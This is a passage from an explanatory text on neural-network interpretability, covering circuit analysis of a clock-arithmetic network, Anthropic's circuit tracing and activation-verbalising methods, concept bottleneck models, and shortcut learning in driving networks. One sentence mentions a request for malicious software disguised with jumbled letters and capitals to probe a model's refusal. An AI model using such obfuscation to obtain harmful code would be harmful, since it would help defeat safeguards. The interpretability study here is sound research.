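Nanda and colleagues found this method by noticing that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They measured the waves' frequencies and traced them through the weights. Of the 512 units, 433 closely matched a simple formula in the sines and cosines of one key frequency. These units supply the products in the identities, and the weights after them add up the results.

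The regular waves could still have been a by-product of some other method, so the team replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the loss again. For comparison, giving every answer the same probability gives a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the output scores with the best-fitting sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
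| Remove everything but the key frequencies from the output scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove the ten directions (a sine and a cosine per key frequency) from the units' activations | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the key frequencies from the output also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Without the ten directions, the network did worse than guessing. When its output contained only what the explanation describes, it did better than with its full output, so the rest was mostly noise.

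Knowing the solution also changed the team's understanding of how training had reached it. They went back to earlier versions of the network and tested how much each one depended on the key frequencies. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, accuracy on new sums stayed poor, so a behavioural test would have shown no progress. Inside the network, the circular method was steadily replacing memorised answers. Accuracy improved suddenly only when weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, removed the remaining memorisation. This is a strong point in favour of looking inside the network, though the team could make these measurements only because they already knew the final solution, and they could not predict when the jump would come.

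The account has some gaps. It leaves 79 units without a good formula, and the five cosines explain only 95% of the variation in the output scores. Producing it also took a lot of manual work, on a task with a known mathematical structure. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found the same trigonometric addition in an image generator that adds pictures of numbers. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn other algorithms for the task.

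### Tracing circuits in a language model

Anthropic's circuit tracing of 2025 was an attempt to do something similar for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model released the year before. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and ordinary layers of units process the information at each token. Ameisen and colleagues proceed in these steps:

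1. They train a set of features to imitate the ordinary layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, with a reconstruction loss and a sparsity rule, but it predicts what the layers will output instead of rebuilding their input, and one feature can contribute to many later layers. The largest set for Haiku has 30 million features.
2. They swap these features in for the units, which gives a more readable "replacement model".
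3. For one particular prompt, they copy the attention patterns from the original model and add correction terms wherever the replacement is wrong, so that the two models' outputs match exactly.
4. They calculate how much each active feature contributes to every later one and to the predicted token. The result is a graph, which can have millions of connections, and a program then removes the least important ones.
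5. People name the remaining features and group those that play the same part.
6. They suppress or swap features in the original model and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

Lindsey and colleagues applied this to the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". In the graph, features for Dallas lead to features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". The graph also contains a more direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento", as expected from the graph.

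They also gave Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, ending in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote any of the second line, and changing them at that point changed the rhyme. They found such features in about half the poems they examined.

Haiku's method for adding 36 and 59 is much less tidy than the small network's. On one path, features for the approximate size of each number lead to a sum of roughly 92. On another, a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leads to a sum that ends in 5. Together they favour 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column and kept the tens digit from the other path. That fits the account well, but when they suppressed the features for the final 9, the model answered 91, not the 92 that the same reasoning predicts.

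### How much the graphs cover

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried. They say that this share is hard to measure precisely, and that the published cases are successes. Even in those cases, the mechanisms they describe are a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement is one source of loss. In Haiku, the largest set of features left a reconstruction error of about 22%. In a smaller, 18-layer research model, the replacement model and the original had the same most likely next token on half of a varied set of test prompts that left out the easiest predictions. The correction terms close these gaps numerically, but nobody can interpret them. When a request to write malicious software was disguised with jumbled letters and capitals, nearly all the activity on the jumbled words went into correction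 terms, and the graph could not show why the model had refused.

Copying the attention patterns leaves another gap in the graphs. In a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, Haiku picked option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as correct, but didn't show why the model had marked B as correct, because that step depended on attention. The Transformer Circuits Thread, the online journal of Anthropic's researchers, lists a July 2025 paper of theirs that gives a way to include attention patterns in the graphs. They had already released the basic tools for use on models with public weights (Anthropic, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025).

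### Reading activations as words

The newest methods skip the diagram and turn activations directly into language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a language model as a pair. One receives an activation vector h and writes a short text z about it. The other sees only the text and tries to rebuild the vector. Training reduces the average of

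‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the rebuilt vector. If the text leaves out something important, the second model can't restore it, so the first has a reason to write informative descriptions. The texts capture 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

The loss doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. It stays readable largely because the team first trained both models on ordinary summaries, then penalised the one that writes the text for straying too far. The texts contain false details, such as the name of a king the passage never mentioned, but the general theme is usually right. To test whether the texts were related to the output, the team returned to the rabbit couplet, this time with Claude Opus 4.6. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the text and made matching edits, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations.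 This changed the rhyme about half the time.

*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an independent evaluation, found that the descriptions can reveal information that a model doesn't give when asked. In one task, Qwen3-8B, an open language model, had to identify the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when it read descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the essays themselves.

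Another method, the Jacobian lens, produces a ranked list of words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how it works. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations h would change the final layer, both at the current token and at later ones. They average the answer over a thousand prompts, which gives a matrix J:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

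Multiplying h by J, and then by the weights the model uses to turn its final activations into words, gives a score for every token in its vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens are those that activations like h tend to make the model produce at some point, averaged over many contexts.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. "Spider" appeared in the lens's list partway through the layers, though it was in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" while the model read a Spanish passage, it changed its answer about which language the passage was in, but it could still continue the passage in fluent Spanish. The lens doesn't capture whatever the model used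 to do this. The patterns it picks out make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. It also works only for concepts that fit in a single token, and its lists are mostly unreadable for the first third of the layers.

Both methods are easier to use than a graph with thousands of connections, and Anthropic has used them to audit models before release. They show what an activation contains at one point, and the swaps show that later layers use those contents, but none of this shows how the weights compute "spider" from a phrase about webs, or "8" from "spider".

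### What a complete account would take

A complete account of a network would name its parts, give each a role, and explain how they combine, precisely enough for someone to work out the output for any input and the effect of changing any part. The explanation of the addition network nearly meets this standard. It covers all 12,769 inputs, and a programmer could build a working adder from it. Barez and colleagues call seeking such accounts "ambitious" interpretability, and distinguish it from a pragmatic kind, where the goal is only enough understanding for a particular task.

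No one has come close to such an account of a large language model. Each of Anthropic's graphs explains one token of the response to one prompt, so the explanation may not hold for another prompt. The features are also often too narrow to apply across prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during" and looked for a feature that was active in all of them, but found none. They could also study the connections between features without reference to any prompt. This would be a step towards a general account, but they found the connections hard to interpret outside a few areas such as arithmetic.

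Predicting the effects of changes is also still difficult. Ameisen and colleagues say that the graphs should ideally let someone predict how changing any feature at any layer would affect any other. In practice, the predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect, which is far better than chance. The predictions got much worse for effects many layers later.

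The analysis also takes a lot of labour. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, understanding a graph took a few hours of human effort, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. A car that makes ten decisions a second makes 600 in a minute. At three hours each, explaining them all would take 1,800 hours, or about a year of full-time work. Many of those decisions would presumably share an explanation, and AI systems can take over much of the work. But faster analysis alone wouldn't fill in the correction terms, because nobody has yet found the features that belong there.

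## The view that the internals should be constrained

Anyone who explains a finished network has to work with whatever solution training happened to produce. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that where errors could do serious harm, people should instead decide beforehand what sort of structure they can understand, and search only among models that have it. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) is mainly about courts and hospitals. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues also discuss self-driving cars. They argue that, however reliable the cars were, it would be a problem if a vision system malfunctioned and caused a crash and nobody could find the reason.

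### The case against explaining afterwards

Rudin mainly criticises explanations that consist of a second, simpler model built to imitate the first. Such an explanation can't match the original everywhere, because if it did, people could use it instead of the original. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a user can't tell in which cases.

Even an imitation that agrees perfectly with a model may not show how the model works. In American data on reoffending, age and criminal record are correlated with race, so an imitation that uses race can match a model that does not. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica overlooked this when it analysed COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a linear model that included race, then concluded that COMPAS itself depended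 on race.

Rudin also objects to heat maps. She shows two for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. The maps show which part of the image the network used, but not how it used it.

These objections apply more to some work in mechanistic interpretability than to other work. Nanda and colleagues' formulas for the clock-arithmetic network could almost replace the units they described. Anthropic's replacement model for Haiku is much closer to what Rudin warns about. One hospital network had learned to use the word "portable", printed on x-rays from a certain type of machine, and Rudin concedes that even an explanation method applied after training would have exposed this shortcut.

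She also claims that black boxes are often unnecessary. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but on data from Broward County, Florida, it did about as well as a list of three rules found by a search algorithm. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The long form also makes typing errors more likely. If 1% of entries are wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake.

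But COMPAS is a poor substitute for a neural network as an example, because experts designed it by hand, and Rudin says people could probably understand it if its owner published it. Her work on New York's power grid is a better example. Her team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions from messy records, some of them more than a century old. The algorithms differed by at most 1% in performance, but engineers at the power company could read the simple models, and their comments helped the team find faults in the data. Correcting those faults improved the predictions significantly.

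### Many good models, some of them simple

*Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) explains such results by the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the existence of many different models with about the same error. Breiman thought accurate models had to be complicated, but Rudin argues that if many models are about equally good, some are likely to be simple enough to read. The effect is most common where outcomes are partly random, as with crimes or manhole fires, because no model can predict them almost perfectly and many do about as well as the best.

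To find a readable model, Rudin and colleagues change what training minimises:

(1/n) · Σᵢ Loss(f, zᵢ) + C · Penalty(f), subject to Constraint(f)

Here f is the model and the zᵢ are the n training examples. The penalty grows as the model becomes harder to understand, and C sets how much accuracy an engineer would give up for a lower penalty. The constraint excludes some models altogether. The choice of penalty and constraint depends on the field. Limiting a model of medical records to a few terms makes it easier to follow, but limiting an image classifier to five pixels would not make it any clearer.

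In the toy car, every pair of weights that sums to 1 has zero loss. Adding the penalty C·|w₂| leaves (1, 0) as the only minimum, and this better model is just as accurate. However, an engineer would already have to suspect the dashboard light to write that penalty. A penalty on the number of nonzero weights favours simpler models, but it is the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Simplicity would still help in a model with a thousand inputs, because a person who found the dashboard light in a list of three cues would know that something was wrong.

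It is less clear how far the argument extends to vision. Rudin says that very complex networks dominate vision and language, where the right answer is hardly random, since a picture of a chair always contains a chair. The reasoning about noise therefore doesn't apply there. The 2021 paper maintains that interpretable networks match black boxes even on the hardest vision benchmarks, but it also sets a lower standard for interpretability in vision, where people need only be able to look at the intermediate steps, not follow the full calculation.

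Driving involves both kinds of problem. A human driver's choice to pass a traffic island on the left or the right is partly random, while the presence of a cyclist in the road is not. Rudin's reasoning therefore gives more reason to hope for a readable model of how to choose between paths than for a readable model of vision.

Rudin (2018) suggests a law against deploying a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same task. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), which Rudin co-wrote, recommends interpretable models as the default for many such decisions. The stricter rule would currently change little for camera-based driving, because no fully interpretable model has matched the large networks. The work that matters for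 cars is on partly interpretable networks.

### Concept bottlenecks

A concept bottleneck is a layer of human-named concepts through which every decision must pass. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built such networks by resizing one layer so that it had one unit per concept. Everything up to that layer, g, turns the image x into concepts, and everything after it, f, turns the concepts into the answer, f(g(x)). People label each training image with its concepts as well as the answer, and training minimises

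Loss(answer) + λ · Σⱼ Loss(concept j)

With λ close to zero, this is ordinary training for behaviour. A larger λ makes the units agree more closely with the labels. Koh and colleagues call this joint training. In sequential training, they train g first, then f on g's outputs. In independent training, they train f on the human labels instead, so it doesn't receive g's mistakes as input until the network is in use.

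They tried all three on two tasks. One was to grade arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs. The other was to identify which of 200 species a bird in a photograph belonged to, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in arthritis grade | Wrong bird species | Wrong bird attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
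| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard, without concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (using probes) |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on x-rays, but it lowered accuracy on birds by at least 2.4 percentage points. The last column shows that simple probes on the standard network made about three times as many mistakes about the attributes as the networks that had trained on them. This supports Rudin's view over that of people who would rather look for concepts after training.

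A bottleneck also lets a person correct the network. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, they can change that one value and the network will recompute its grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections and found that accuracy improved substantially. They point out that the corrections are meaningful only if the units match the concepts.

### How extra information gets through

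The units can match the labels and still carry other things. Suppose the toy car has a single concept, "car ahead braking", and the unit for it gives these outputs:

| Car ahead | Dashboard light | Output of the concept unit |
|---|---|---|
| Braking | On | 0.95 |
| Braking | Off | 0.85 |
| Not braking | On | 0.15 |
| Not braking | Off | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the unit is right about the car ahead every time. But the later layers receive the number itself rather than a yes or no, so they can also use it to detect whether the light is on. If an engineer changes the concept from "yes" to "no" by replacing 0.95 with 0.05, the later layers also respond as if the light were off.

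Researchers call this leakage, and the concept loss does little to prevent it. With a logarithmic loss, giving 0.85 instead of 0.95 raises the loss by about 0.11. Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01 for the birds, which would reduce that increase to about 0.001, so training would favour the leak whenever it lowered the main task's loss by more than that. Their joint network did better on birds than the other two bottlenecks, and they note that joint training can alter the concepts to improve the final answer. Leakage may be part of that improvement.

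Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace the problem to the form of the loss. It requires each unit to contain its concept but never forbids the unit to contain anything else. In the worst case, a unit could encode the whole image and still satisfy it. They add a third term:

γ · Σⱼ ‖zⱼ − t(cⱼ)‖²

zⱼ is the output of unit j and t(cⱼ) is a target that depends only on the concept's label. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The toy car's unit would then have to give 3 whenever the car ahead brakes, whether or not the light is on. Training also adds random noise to the unit's output, which makes small differences such as 0.95 and 0.85 less useful as a code.

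*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) mentions the simpler remedies of training the two halves separately or passing on only a yes or no for each concept. All of these remedies have a drawback, because leakage improves performance most when the named concepts are not enough for the task, which Almudévar and colleagues say is typical of real problems. Without a concept for whether a bird is walking, a driving network must either leak the difference between Elluswamy's chickens and geese or ignore it. Adding concepts helps, but somebody has to label them in every training image.

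Even if the leaks were closed, a concept could still have the wrong name. If the light is on exactly when the car ahead is braking in all the recordings, a unit labelled "car ahead braking" can get every label right by responding to the light alone. The bottleneck then moves the shortcut from the decision to the concept. Koh and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that false cues can produce high concept accuracy on a skewed test set.

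The bird data used to train concept bottleneck models gave every bird of a species the same attributes, so a network could recognise the species first and then infer the wing colour, the reverse of the intended order. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used post-hoc methods to examine what the concept units responded to, and found that the units did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input. Even a network built to be readable may therefore need checking with the post-hoc tools that Rudin would like to do without.

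### Maps and forecasts inside driving networks

Driving networks more often use named intermediate outputs without forcing the decision through them. UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving* in December 2022, combines the camera images into a view of the scene from above. Separate parts of the network then track other road users, draw the lanes, forecast how everyone will move, predict which areas will be occupied, and plan a path. Each part has its own loss, and training minimises the total:

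Loss(tracking) + Loss(map) + Loss(motion) + Loss(occupancy) + Loss(plan)

The first four terms penalise mistakes that a comparison with the human path might miss. A network that draws the kerb in the wrong place gets a worse score even if its path is good. After a failure, engineers can also check the map and the forecasts to see, for example, whether the network had detected a parked van that the car hit.

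But the planning part receives lists of learned numbers from the earlier parts, instead of the finished lane lines and forecasts, and it also receives the view from above. It can therefore use information that appears in none of the readable outputs. This avoids the loss of detail that Elluswamy objects to in separate modules, but it also means a correct map does not prove that the network used the map to steer. Koh and colleagues make the same point about any network that predicts concepts alongside its answer, since changing a concept by hand does not change the answer. UniAD's occupancy forecast is an exception, because a final step shifts the path away from places that the forecast marks as occupied.

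### Training with most weights at zero

An engineer can also constrain the wiring and leave the concepts open. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, which describes small language models trained on computer code with nearly all their weights held at zero. This uses the constraint in Rudin's formula and not the penalty:

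minimise Loss(w), subject to at most K nonzero weights

After each training step, the algorithm keeps the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is left. Each unit then has few connections, so training is less likely to spread one concept over many units, and a person has far fewer connections to trace.

In Python, a piece of quoted text must close with the same type of quotation mark, single or double, that opened it. The OpenAI team found a circuit for this in one of the sparse models. One early unit detects that there is a quotation mark, another distinguishes single from double, and a later attention step copies the opening mark's type to the end of the text. The circuit still did the task after the team removed the rest of the network. Across a set of similarly simple tasks, the circuits in the sparse models were about 16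 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss.

Nobody has to choose concepts or label anything in a sparse model, so no unit has a label that could leave out some of the information it carries. People still have to work out what each unit does, as they do in any network, and the circuits cover small tasks. OpenAI also estimates that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. A company therefore could not sensibly build a full driving network this way, though it might learn something from a small one.

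### A concept layer in a real car

The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) takes much less work to build, because it adds a concept bottleneck to an existing driving network. Engineers at the robotaxi company Motional and researchers at MIT published it in *Nature* on September 2, 2026. They started with an experimental planner that had learned from 80 hours of human driving to score candidate paths. They froze its lower layers and replaced its last layer with a layer of named concepts, such as "close to cyclist" and "approaching stopped vehicle", followed by a new layer that scores the paths.

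The concepts came from a data set of 130 million labelled driving scenes, according to MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. The team also trained CW-Net to make the same decisions as the original planner. Tomov (2026) reports in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* that driving capability changed by less than 1% on benchmarks. In an earlier version of the paper, from December 2025, two measures changed by 1.1% and 1.3%, both in CW-Net's favour.

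The team put CW-Net in a robotaxi with a safety driver and a display of the active concepts. The December 2025 version describes three cases, involving parked cars, a traffic cone and a cyclist, and Motional has published an account of the last two. In the cone case, the car kept stopping near the cone, and the driver blamed the cone. But the display showed "approaching stopped vehicle" when no such vehicle was there. The car still stopped after the researchers removed the cone. Tomov says the planner was "hallucinating" a vehicle because of its past training data.

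In the cyclist case, the car stopped every time it came near a cyclist, so the driver assumed that the planner had taken the cyclist into account. But the activation for "close to cyclist" was low, and the driver became more careful. Later analysis showed that the driver was right to do so. The car's perception system had detected the cyclist, but nobody had configured the experimental planner to receive information about cyclists, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. The planner chose paths that would have led to a collision, and a separate emergency system braked each time.

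Someone who watched only the car's behaviour would have recorded a series of successful stops. This is probably the project's best argument for examining more than behaviour, although an engineer could also have found the fault by checking the planner's list of inputs or by running the planner without the emergency system.

Studies with larger groups gave similar results. In one, reported in the December 2025 version, 120 people rated how far they agreed with a wrong explanation of the car's behaviour. The average rating was 3.37 among those who saw CW-Net's concepts and 5.46 among those who did not. The Rundown describes different studies, from the *Nature* version. One had nine Motional experts and 30 other people, and another compared concepts with information about speed and steering among 99 participants. People who saw the concepts predicted the car's behaviour better, including during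 surprising events in the study of 99. These studies don't show that the display would prevent crashes. A safety driver has to read it in time, and according to the team's project page, drivers needed time to interpret the probabilities it showed.

### Whether the concepts mean what they are called

Tomov calls the explanations "causally faithful" because the planner can act only on the concepts. He writes that if the car brakes, a concept triggered it. This is true when the planner brakes, but in the cyclist case the emergency system braked the car without any concept triggering it.

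The concept classifier's performance raises a more serious doubt about the names. The December 2025 version reports an accuracy of 54% and a precision of 23%, so when the classifier reported a concept, the labels agreed less than a quarter of the time. MIT AeroAstro says that the large data set lets CW-Net identify concepts accurately in many settings, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. The Rundown also mentions errors in concept classification in the published results.

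Some of these errors could be informative. If the planner wrongly treats an empty road as though it held a stopped vehicle, a faithful display should show a stopped vehicle, and a comparison with the labels would count that as a mistake. But the same reading would appear if the unit called "approaching stopped vehicle" responded to something else that happened to coincide with stopped vehicles in the training data, such as a shadow or a bend in the track. Removing the cone showed that the car would stop without it, but not that the planner had represented a vehicle. Setting the concept to zero by hand would test whether it caused the stop, but not whether the unit's name is correct.

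The car also drives as well as before, which is slightly suspicious. If the planner can use only its concepts, and those are so often wrong, it should drive worse than the original unless the concepts matter little in most scenes or their graded outputs carry more information than their names suggest. Such leakage would explain the result, because training rewarded the new layers for reproducing the old planner's decisions as well as for matching the labels. One could check for leakage by passing on only a yes or no for each concept and measuring how much worse the car drove.

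A rough display may be good enough for a safety driver. The low cyclist reading made the driver more cautious, which was the right response. An engineer who wants to repair the planner needs more, because the frozen layers do most of the processing that turns the scene into something a concept layer can use, and CW-Net leaves those layers unchanged. When CW-Net wrongly detects a stopped vehicle on an empty track, the cause is somewhere in those layers, and finding it would take the same kind of work as explaining any other trained network.

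## Does good behaviour fix the solution inside?

If every network that drives well had to solve the task in the same way, engineers could explain one network and apply the explanation to the rest, and a good enough driving test would rule out reliance on the dashboard light. The toy car shows that a low loss on recordings doesn't guarantee a particular solution, but it has only two weights and its data were chosen to make the point. The evidence from real networks is more mixed. Whether good behaviour fixes the solution depends partly on how demanding the test is, and partly on how much detail counts as part of the solution.

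### More information and worse driving

The dashboard light was a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the idea on two simple control problems and three Atari games. They trained networks by behaviour cloning on two versions of each task, using the same architecture and demonstrations for both. In only one version did the network's input include the expert's previous action, which appeared in the games as a small number on the screen.

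All the networks reached almost zero error on held-out demonstrations. But when they had to act on their own, those that could see the previous action needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others, or never did. Experts usually repeat their previous action, so a network can match the demonstrations well by doing the same, even though this makes it play badly.

De Haan and colleagues also reprint a driving result that Wang and colleagues obtained in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. Two identical networks learned to drive from overhead images, and one of them also received the car's recent path. That network predicted held-back demonstrations better, with an error of 0.83 against 0.99, but it averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4 and needed more than twice as many interventions. These averages varied a lot between runs, though the network with less information did better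 on every measure of actual driving.

Here the network that drove worse had the lower error on held-back data, and the same happened in the game Pong. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* calls such failures structural. The misleading cue helps to predict the recorded answer, so a network can't get the best possible score without using it, and the task is not strictly underdetermined. One example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious patches of skin. Training such a network again should produce the same fault. In an underdetermined task like the toy car, where the loss is the same whether the model relies on the light or on the car ahead, the fault can change from one run to the next.

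### Planning without the cameras

The car's own motion offers a similar shortcut. In *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to predict a car's path over the next three seconds without any images. Its input was 21 numbers giving the car's recent positions and headings, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. On average, its path was 0.29 m from the human driver's, compared with 0.37 m for VAD, a camera-based planner that also detects vehicles and draws a map. The small network had two or three more collisions than VAD out of 4,819 cases.

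The command contained part of the answer because the team, as is usual, derived the command from where the human driver went next. Without the command, the error was 0.35 m, so most of the performance came from the car's motion. Zhai and colleagues call their network "an impractical toy" that could not drive on a real road.

A blind network that matches VAD does not prove that VAD ignores its cameras. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, tested this directly by changing VAD's inputs:

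| Change to VAD's input | Average distance from the human path |
|---|---|
| None | 0.37 m |
| All camera images blank | 0.46 m |
| Reported speed halved | 3.19 m |
| Reported speed set to zero | 6.16 m |

With blank images, VAD's scores for detecting objects and drawing the map fell to zero, but its planned path was only 9 cm worse on average. The images did make some difference, since without them the share of paths that crossed the edge of the road rose from 2.5% to 3.7%.

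The blank images are better evidence of a shortcut than the sensitivity to speed. A car going half as fast covers half the distance in the same time, so any good planner should shorten its path when the reported speed is lower. The error at a reported speed of zero is also about twice the error at half speed, as one would expect if VAD mostly multiplies speed by time.

The team also compared activity inside two versions of its own planner, one with data on the car's motion and one without. Without the motion data, the planner's internal map of the scene was most active in the area ahead of the car, while with the data, the activity was mostly close to the car and often behind it. The team suspects that the version with motion data no longer needed much from the images.

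A rule that uses information about the road and a rule that doesn't are different functions, but they give almost the same outputs on nuScenes because most of it is straight driving.

### Fifty copies of one classifier

Even when the recipe stays exactly the same, chance can lead to different functions. The team behind *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the seed for the random choices in training. They also trained 30 copies of a larger model, BiT, which all started from the same weights, learned earlier on a much bigger collection of images. They then tested the copies on distorted pictures and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs of familiar objects in unusual settings. The spread in this table is the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points:

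| Test | ResNet-50 accuracy | Spread | BiT accuracy | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Pixelated images | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The ResNet-50 copies' scores varied about 20 times as much on pixelated images as on the standard test. Copies that did slightly better on the standard test were not reliably better on the distorted images, so nobody could have used the standard scores to pick out the robust ones.

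The same thing happened with ten classifiers of diabetic eye disease that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. Their accuracy varied more on images from a camera type missing from the training data than on the standard test. In a similar experiment on skin conditions, the differences between classifiers were hard to explain by chance for only one of the four skin types analysed, a result the team calls exploratory.

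Two networks that respond differently to the same picture can't be doing the same computation, so these experiments can reveal a difference without anyone looking inside the networks. But the experiments can't show whether networks that agree on every input also compute their answers in the same way. Answering that question requires a task small enough to test on every possible input.

### Clocks and pizzas

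Clock arithmetic is such a task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to do arithmetic on a 59-hour clock. The networks were like the one Nanda and colleagues had analysed, but some appeared to use a different method from that network.

Both methods begin by placing each number on a circle. The "clock" method, which Nanda and colleagues had found, adds the two angles by multiplying sines and cosines. The "pizza" method takes the point midway between the two numbers:

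midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. Their midpoint is at 210°, halfway out from the centre. Doubling 210° gives 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. For 1 and 1, the midpoint is the point for 1, at 30°, and doubling that also gives 60°. The directions 30° and 210° are opposite each other, so both midpoints lie on one line through the centre, as do the midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 2. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on, or which slice of the pizza it is in.

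The network can double an angle this way without multiplication, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU units can easily compute absolute values. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is always the centre. On a 12-hour clock, 12 and 6 have the same midpoint as 1 and 7, but the first pair adds to 6 and the second to 8. On a 59-hour clock no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are, and the network compensates by combining several circles on which different pairs are nearly opposite.

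The two methods give each candidate answer c a different score:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Zhong and colleagues used this difference to tell the clock and pizza methods apart. When they kept one circle at a time in a network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the output scores, and the clock formula about 75%. In an ordinary transformer, the score for the correct answer depended much less on the difference between a and b than in the fixed-attention network, as the clock formula predicts.

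The strength of attention largely determined which method the networks learned. When the team varied it smoothly between fixed and normal, networks switched from the pizza method to the clock method at a fairly sharp boundary. Wider networks needed stronger attention to switch. Some networks seemed to use both methods. All of the networks in this comparison got every test sum right.

Many other networks fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer networks passed a strict test for circular arrangements of the numbers, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Nobody has worked out in detail how the rest do the task.

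These networks compute the same function in different ways if we count only the chosen answer as behaviour. Their scores differ, because a pizza network is less confident about numbers that are nearly opposite, so they compute different functions if we count the scores too.

### Are they really different algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one method. This method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers from 0 to 90 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

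In the networks, units with the same frequency narrow down the answer in a similar but less exact way. Each unit is active for a group of answers that are neighbours on that frequency's circle, and the right answer scores highest because it gets support at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to separate the right answer clearly from the rest grows only as the logarithm of the number of hours on the clock, and they found the same growth in trained networks. In networks with one to four layers, they could usually replace the units with simple wave formulas without losing accuracy.

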